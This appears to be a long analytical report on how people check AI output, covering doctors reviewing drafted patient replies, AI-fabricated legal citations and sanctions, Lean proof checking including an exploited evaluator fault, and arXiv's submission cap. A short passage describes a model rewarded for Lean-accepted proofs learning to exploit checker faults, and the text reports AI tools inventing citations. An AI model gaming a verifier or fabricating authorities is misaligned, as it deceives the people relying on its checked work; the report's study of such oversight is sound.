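A Dartmouth team analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors and concluded that editing an AI draft may take longer than writing a reply (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). The team compared AI drafts with doctors' real replies, which is weaker evidence about time than the pilots' activity logs. However, the pilots used models that are now old, and a current model would probably write more drafts that doctors want to use.

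### Four planted errors

A doctor who uses more AI drafts has more chances to send a bad one. In an oncology simulation that Hu and colleagues reviewed, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death.

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would notice such drafts. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the simulation, in which 20 practising primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafted replies and edited them as they saw fit. Four of the drafts contained a significant error:

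- a misspelt medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, treated as a stomach bug.

In PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI drafts that contained four errors in total. On average, a physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and at least 13 physicians missed each error. Only five dealt with a child's ketoacidosis, and only one caught all four errors. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

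Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful reading would therefore be misled.

If the five experts in the worked example caught only a third of serious errors instead of 80%, they would find 12 of the 36 in their screened pile instead of 29.

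The trial was small, and no real patient was at risk, which may have made the physicians less careful. But errors were also unusually common, at more than one draft in five. Biro and colleagues suspect that the many error-free drafts made the physicians less attentive. If they are right, physicians could do worse in a clinic where errors are rarer. No group wrote replies unaided, so the trial can't show how many physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis without a draft.

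### Visit notes and X-ray reports

Doctors also sign notes that a program drafts after listening to a consultation. In a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, Paul Lukac and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 physicians to one of two such programs or to their usual way of writing notes. One program reduced the time spent on notes by about 10% compared with usual practice, while the other made no significant difference. Physicians occasionally reported clinically significant inaccuracies, often omissions, but such reports cover only the errors they noticed.

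The evidence from radiology is more encouraging. Jonathan Huang and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 24,000 X-ray reports at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, half of them written with an AI draft. The average time per report fell from 189 seconds to 160, and radiologists who reviewed 800 of the cases found no difference in accuracy. However, the researchers did not assign cases at random, and 800 cases are too few to reveal a small rise in rare, serious errors. Drafts may still suit radiology better than replies to patients, because the radiologist has to look at the image anyway and can compare the draft with it. A doctor checking a reply to a patient may have to search years of records.

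### Why signers miss errors

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, explains why AI errors are hard to catch in her essay *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026, republished by the Kansas Press Association). In 1985 the engineer David Woods described a double bind in automated work, in which the machine in practice makes the decisions but the person remains responsible for them. A doctor checking a drafted reply has to reconstruct the decisions they would have made when writing it, such as what to ask and what to rule out, from text that sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

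Checking also has a less clear end point than writing, because checkers don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what form it would take. If they find one, they must correct it and check again. Feigh cites research in which people who had noticed a mistake were less likely to fix it if doing so took more work. She compares checking to airport security, where screeners miss unusual threats more often than common ones because they come to expect that they will find nothing.

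Doctors can undo some of the benefit of a better model if they check its drafts less carefully. As an invented example, suppose 3% of drafts contain a serious error and doctors catch 80% of these, so 0.6% of the replies they send are wrong. A new model reduces the error rate to 1%, but doctors now catch only a third of the errors, so 0.67% of replies are wrong, slightly more than before. A smaller loss of attention would leave patients better off, but a hospital can't judge the combined system of model and doctor by the model's error rate alone.

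### A Delaware brief from draft to sanction

Courts have dealt with material fabricated by AI since at least 2023. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, their brief had cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and when challenged, they submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written.

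The lawyer in a more recent case knew far more about the risk. *Leiske v. Kidd* is a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He used the tool to help draft and condense the arguments in a brief, left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without checking the authorities himself.

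The lawyer filed the brief on 22 January 2026. According to the court's letter opinion, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the opposing side reported fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions five days later. The lawyer admitted the next day that he had used AI, and he filed a corrected brief. The new version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. When the other side objected again, he complained that they should have come to him before going to the court.

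Months later the judge ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. She did not penalise the firm, which had a written policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. His clients had already won that stage of the dispute.

The firm had adopted the usual safeguards, and three people could have caught the errors. But dividing the work let each of them rely on someone else's reading. In his first letter to the court, the lawyer blamed an oversight in the paralegal's check. Under Rule 11, which governs what lawyers certify when they sign a filing, lawyers cannot pass on responsibility this way. In another case, the federal district court in Kansas found that all five lawyers who had signed filings with fabricated and misrepresented authorities had violated the rule.

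### Checking that a case exists and that it fits

A program can look up a citation in a list of known decisions without understanding the argument. Free Law Project, a non-profit organisation, offers a free service that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it can't find. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the service does not check whether a case supports the point that the lawyer cites it for. Checking that takes a careful reading of the case.

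Suppose a brief cites 30 cases. A program can look up all 30 in seconds, but a lawyer who needs ten minutes to find and read the relevant part of each decision will spend five hours. If two of the cases don't exist, the lookup identifies them but saves the lawyer only 20 minutes of reading.

Quotations are of intermediate difficulty to check, because a program can search a decision for the exact words. In *Leiske*, the correction removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the law, which became harder to detect because a program or reader no longer had a sign to search for those words.

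Other faults take even more expertise to find. A decision may be real but no longer valid because a higher court has overturned it, though commercial databases track this. Hicks also cites tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case would recognise those as mistakes.

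Giving a model access to real court decisions reduces fabrication but doesn't eliminate it. Varun Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that legal research tools that look up documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Newer tools are probably better, but as fake cases become rarer, a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones that a lookup can't catch. Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law.

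### Counting invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the most widely used count. His database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. It leaves out other fake citations and accusations that no court accepted. Many of the listed decisions gave a warning but no penalty.

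*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers, as Hicks notes. Vaquill AI (2026), which sells legal data, counted 4 American entries involving lawyers for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to early October.

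The quarterly total has recently begun to fall. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not many cases, all things considered. He may be right about invented cases, but his count can't show whether misdescriptions of real cases are also declining.

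In a simple model, the number of recorded cases is

filings written with AI × share with an invention × share of those that a court detects and mentions.

The database records only the filings with invented material that courts mention, and the share they mention is unknown. If courts mention 80% of such filings, the 2,334 recorded cases imply a total of about 2,900. If courts mention 1%, the total is more than 230,000. A drop in recorded cases could likewise mean that there are fewer inventions or that they are harder to notice.

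Catching errors in a filing often depends on opposing lawyers having time to read it. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a case in which the opposing lawyers learned of the fabricated citations only after the court had raised them. In another case, the judge urged lawyers to report such errors because they might otherwise go undetected. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) found eight misused or misquoted authorities in a motion on its own, then waited to see what the opposing lawyers would do.

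These records can't provide a reliable error rate. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) compares about 955 documented hallucinations with roughly 40 million American court cases since January 2023, a ratio of one in 42,000. That ratio leaves out undetected hallucinations and counts cases in which nobody used AI.

*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), kept by the barrister Matthew Lee, lists 100 confirmed, suspected or disputed incidents, of which 64% involve people representing themselves and 18% involve lawyers. Lee cautions that these shares don't establish how often either group makes errors. That would require knowing how many filings each group submitted and how closely they were checked.

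### Errors without AI

Defenders of AI drafting can reply that professionals made mistakes long before they had language models. In a rare measurement of such mistakes, the Canadian legal research company Courtready compared case names with citation codes in nearly 2,500 Federal Court decisions and found 38, or about 1.5%, in which a code belonged to a different case (Mach, 2026, *Organization’s audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*). The auditors regard the errors as innocent human ones, and the court has said that it won't use AI in making judgments without first consulting the public.

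These errors are mostly less serious than an invented case, since the named decision exists and a reader can find it. The 1.5% is a share of whole decisions, each of which may cite many cases, so the rate per citation is much lower. The 1.5% also can't be compared directly with the 17% to 33% for research tools, which Magesh and colleagues measured on answers to legal questions. The audit's great advantage over the database of sanctions is that the company scanned every decision, whether or not anyone had complained. A court could audit lawyers' filings the same way, using a program to look up the citations in every filing and experts to read the cases cited in a random sample.

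Some medical comparisons favour AI. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which 13 retina specialists answered 21 questions of the kind patients ask. GPT-4's answers were about as safe as the specialists' own, and answers that specialists wrote with AI help were rated highest for quality. The specialists also reported saving time. In a dermatology study, by contrast, physicians' replies were more accurate and better overall than those of the older GPT-3.5.

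### When a draft stops paying

Whether a draft is worth having depends on the errors in the signed text as well as on the time it takes. Let

- W be the minutes needed to write a reply from scratch
- h be the share of those replies with a serious error
- T be the minutes needed to check and edit a draft
- f be the share of drafts with a serious error
- m be the share of those errors that the doctor misses
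- L be the cost of a serious error that reaches the patient, in minutes of the doctor's time.

The draft pays if

T + f × m × L < W + h × L,

which means that the error rate of the drafts must be below

(W − T + h × L) / (m × L).

Suppose a reply takes five minutes to write and 0.5% of unaided replies contain a serious error. An earlier example equated the harm from an uncaught error with the time spent on 100 reviews of 20 minutes each, so L is 2,000 minutes. The total for a reply written from scratch, including expected harm, is then 5 + 0.005 × 2,000 = 15 minutes. The table assumes that a doctor who takes longer misses fewer errors. It leaves out the time to repair a caught error, which adds little on average.

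| Time to check and edit | Errors missed | Draft pays if its error rate is below | Total cost if 3% of drafts are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Two thirds | 1.05% | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 40% | 1.5% | 27 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 20% | 2.5% | 17 minutes |
| 8 minutes | 10% | 3.5% | 14 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 5% | Never | 18 minutes |

If 3% of drafts are wrong, as in the worked example, only the eight-minute check is better overall than writing from scratch. It is slightly safer but takes the doctor three minutes longer. A one-minute check saves four minutes, but the harm from the errors the doctor misses far outweighs the time saved. A check of 15 minutes or more is no better than writing from scratch, even if the drafts are perfect.

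The result is very different for messages where a mistake would do little harm. If a mistake, such as a wrong appointment time, takes 20 minutes to fix, a one-minute check is worthwhile as long as fewer than about 31% of the drafts are wrong. A hospital could therefore have a model draft routine replies and let doctors write those where a mistake could be dangerous, provided it can tell the two apart.

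The doctor's own error rate matters just as much. If 3% of unaided replies contained a serious error instead of 0.5%, the one-minute check would be worthwhile up to a draft error rate of 4.8%. A hospital could measure both rates by planting the same difficult cases among messages with and without drafts and counting the dangerous replies its doctors send.

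## Mathematics and science: machine-checked proofs and overloaded referees

A program can check a mathematical proof. In law, a program can confirm that a court decision exists, but a lawyer still has to read the decision to see whether it supports the argument.

Mathematicians wanted such help long before language models. In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. A panel of 12 referees spent about four years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to rewrite the proof so that a computer could check every step.

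### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs, together with software that checks them. The best known is Lean. A check has four steps:

1. Someone writes the theorem as a formal statement, using definitions from a shared library or new ones.
2. A person or a model writes a proof.
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps.
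4. A small program called the kernel compares each step with a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them.

A proof assistant's kernel rejects any invalid step, whoever wrote it, so nobody needs to trust the proof's author. A person reads only the statement, the definitions behind it and the assumptions, and judges none of the argument, whereas a debate protocol still requires a person to judge one small piece of it.

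The time this reading takes does not grow with the length of the proof. Suppose a referee needs an hour for each page of a 200-page proof, while the formal statement and its new definitions take up 60 lines at five minutes each. The referee spends 200 hours without the proof assistant and 5 hours with it. If the proof were twice as long, the referee would spend 400 hours without the proof assistant and still 5 hours with it.

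The checking software can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a memory fault in the proof assistant Lean's native evaluation, a shortcut that runs a calculation as ordinary compiled code and accepts the result. Trail of Bits could prove that a piece of text was empty using Lean's ordinary evaluator, and that it was not empty using native evaluation. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the company could also "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory fault about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch between the two evaluators within five days.

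A reader can guard against this by having Lean list everything a proof assumes, since native evaluation normally adds an entry. This check matters more if a developer rewards a model for every proof Lean accepts, because the model may learn to exploit such faults.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Suppose a mathematician asks a model to show that there are positive whole numbers a, b and c for which

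a/(b + c) + b/(a + c) + c/(a + b) = 4.

This is a hard puzzle, and the numbers in its smallest solution have about 80 digits each. The model writes this formal statement, in which ∃ means "there exist", ℕ stands for the whole numbers from zero up, and ∧ means "and":

∃ a b c : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ 0 < c ∧ a/(b + c) + b/(a + c) + c/(a + b) = 4

The equation matches the mathematician's symbol for symbol. The model's one-line proof sets a = 8, b = 1 and c = 1, and Lean accepts it.

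In ordinary arithmetic these numbers give 8/2 + 1/9 + 1/9, or about 4.22. But when Lean divides whole numbers, it rounds the result down, so 1/9 is 0 and the sum is exactly 4. The proof is valid, but it solves a different and trivial puzzle. If the statement declared the numbers as fractions, the one-line proof would fail.

A referee who checked only the reasoning would miss this mistake, because catching it requires knowing what the mathematician meant and how Lean defines division. An implausibly short proof of a hard theorem warns the reader that the formal statement may be wrong, but that warning is absent when a slightly wrong statement has a long proof.

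Assumptions can also make a theorem worthless. Reservoir, a directory of Lean packages, lists a project on the P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Some of the project's assumptions were impossible. Any statement can be proved from an impossible assumption, so a result that depends on one is not evidence about P and NP. A formal proof in Lean exposed the flaw, but only after someone thought to test the assumptions.

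### The Navier–Stokes proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asked whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could, according to the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that it can. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in roughly 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it.

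The agents produced about 130 billion tokens of text while solving the problem. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 3,000 working years to read it all. Nobody had to, because the proof was checked in Lean. According to Quanta Magazine, that check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can repeat it without trusting OpenAI.

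People still had to establish which theorem the agents had proved. The official problem has four versions, and OpenAI proved the two called C and D, which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026) describes a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup with no outside force that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released that month. This proof also has a computer-checkable version. Its result is stronger because it shows that the fluid's own motion is enough to cause blowup. A headline could describe both results in the same words, so a reader has to check the formal statement to see whether it includes an outside force.

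According to Scientific American, Buckmaster and Alpöge had already used Lean to confirm a proof about the Euler equations, which leave out friction. The Next Web reported that they published the Lean files with their preprints.

Mathematicians can also quickly set aside a claim if its Lean file is missing. In January 2026, a newcomer to a Lean discussion forum asked about a claimed Lean proof that the Navier–Stokes equations always behave well. An experienced user replied in the thread, *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (Freeman, 2026), that the promised file had not appeared, so no expert had to search a long argument for its flaw. Later proofs have reached the opposite conclusion.

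### What people did after the machine check

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with a list of conditions that each involve three yes-or-no variables. Solving it means deciding whether some choice of answers meets every condition. Trying every combination for n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that every method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n, and researchers had relied on it to argue that many other problems are hard. OpenAI published a refutation on 26 October 2026 with a machine-checked proof.

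Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, noted that people still had to check what the formal statement meant. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked it within a day of the announcement and found that the Lean statement expressed the intended result correctly, but with a weaker bound on the running time than the one in the paper's main theorem. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis, but anyone relying on the paper's faster running time has to check that part of the argument some other way.

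Szeider also worked out when the new algorithm begins to save time, which the paper had not stated. The algorithm searches every combination, like the simplest method, unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store such a puzzle. The theorem is correct, but it would not make a company's scheduling software faster. Checking the proof in Lean could not have shown this, because the formal statement does not cover speed on puzzles of practical size.

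Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song did similar work on an AI-generated algorithm for minimum spanning trees, which connect every point in a network using links with the smallest possible total weight. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), Scott Aaronson quotes them saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own contribution was to verify, simplify and clarify. A proof assistant could in principle take over the verification, but simplifying and clarifying require someone to understand why the algorithm works.

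### Correct but not understood

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, object to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that a solution is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Mathematicians valued hard problems partly because solving one used to require new ideas that other people could learn and reuse. A company that optimises for solutions alone may get them without the ideas, much as a language model can raise its reward score without writing better answers.

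In *The Purpose of Proofs*, Fortnow questions what formal proofs provide besides certainty. He asks whether a Lean proof about P and NP would satisfy anyone who could not understand it, and he worries that translating proofs into Lean takes time away from finding new ones. The second concern is weaker now that a model can translate a major proof in 17 hours.

The simpler proofs of the October result suggest that people can understand a machine's discovery soon after it is made. But that result overturned a central assumption of the field, so many experts had a reason to study it at once, whereas a minor theorem may never attract their attention.

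For many high-stakes uses, it is valuable to be certain that a statement is true even without understanding its proof. An engineer who needs to know that a braking program never exceeds a given delay may not care whether the proof is elegant, but does need to understand the statement, including what it assumes about the brakes.

### Papers without a checker

Most scientific claims have no formal statement for a program to check. Redoing a calculation can expose a mistake even in an expert's answer key. But whether a drug works depends on what happens to patients, so someone has to judge the experiment.

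The strain is visible at arXiv, a public server where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators screen submissions for scholarly interest and basic quality, which takes far less work than refereeing. On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. The October figure in the table comes from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), and the others come from Boboris.

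| Month | Papers submitted |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026, the last month before the cap | 40,363 |
| October 2026, the first month with the cap | 42,152 |

Much of the recent growth was sudden. Physics Today reported a monthly average of roughly 24,000 papers around the start of 2026. September's papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

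According to Gault (2026), arXiv reported more thin, narrow papers, more studies split into several articles, and more dense AI-written papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors take up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time, so good papers can wait days or weeks. arXiv had already restricted review articles in computer science, required new authors to find an endorser, and threatened one-year bans for careless AI-written work.

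The cap is meant to reduce the number of outputs that need checking, whereas sampling, escalation and the other ways of saving labour take the number of outputs as given. Avasthi (2026) objects that the pace of science now depends on how much time volunteers have instead of how much science people do. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, and a careful paper uses up as much of it as a careless one. She is right about these drawbacks, but without a limit, a careful author's paper may have to wait behind those of someone who submits ten a month.

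October's total was 4% higher than September's, but one month's total can't show that the cap failed, because submissions might have risen further without it. For example, if 1,000 people had each been sending five papers a month, the cap would have removed 3,000 papers, and about 4,800 more from everyone else would still have produced October's rise. Authors can also divide submissions among themselves, because the limit applies to the submitter and not to co-authors (telescoper, 2026).

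Submission counts measure the demand for moderation but not the hours moderators worked. If those hours were the same in September 2026 as two years earlier, each paper received about half as much time, but arXiv's announcement doesn't give the total. The counts also don't measure how many bad papers the moderators accepted or what happened to refereeing at journals. A journal or server could measure these by recording the time spent on each paper and having experts carefully re-examine a random sample of what it accepted.

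### Time saved and hypotheses waiting

Scientists also check AI output before they submit anything. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Respondents reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week with AI. According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), that average covers only those who reported a net saving, so the average for all scientists is probably lower.

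*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that 88% of respondents spent more than a tenth of the time they saved with AI on verifying its output, and nearly half of those saving time spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and three quarters.

About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. Codreanu says in Gamble's interview that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, so a longer backlog may mean more good ideas than a laboratory can test, or more poor ones that someone has to sort through. For 44% of respondents, the main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, and faster reading would do little to help them. Google DeepMind's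 *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and funders.

A survey can show where scientists feel short of time, but not how many errors their checking catches. Most of the physicians who overlooked errors in drafted replies said afterwards that they trusted the drafts. Activity logs avoid some problems of self-report. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed more expertise. But a follow-up could be a check or a request for clarification or revision, and the logs cannot record a scientist repeating a measurement at the bench.
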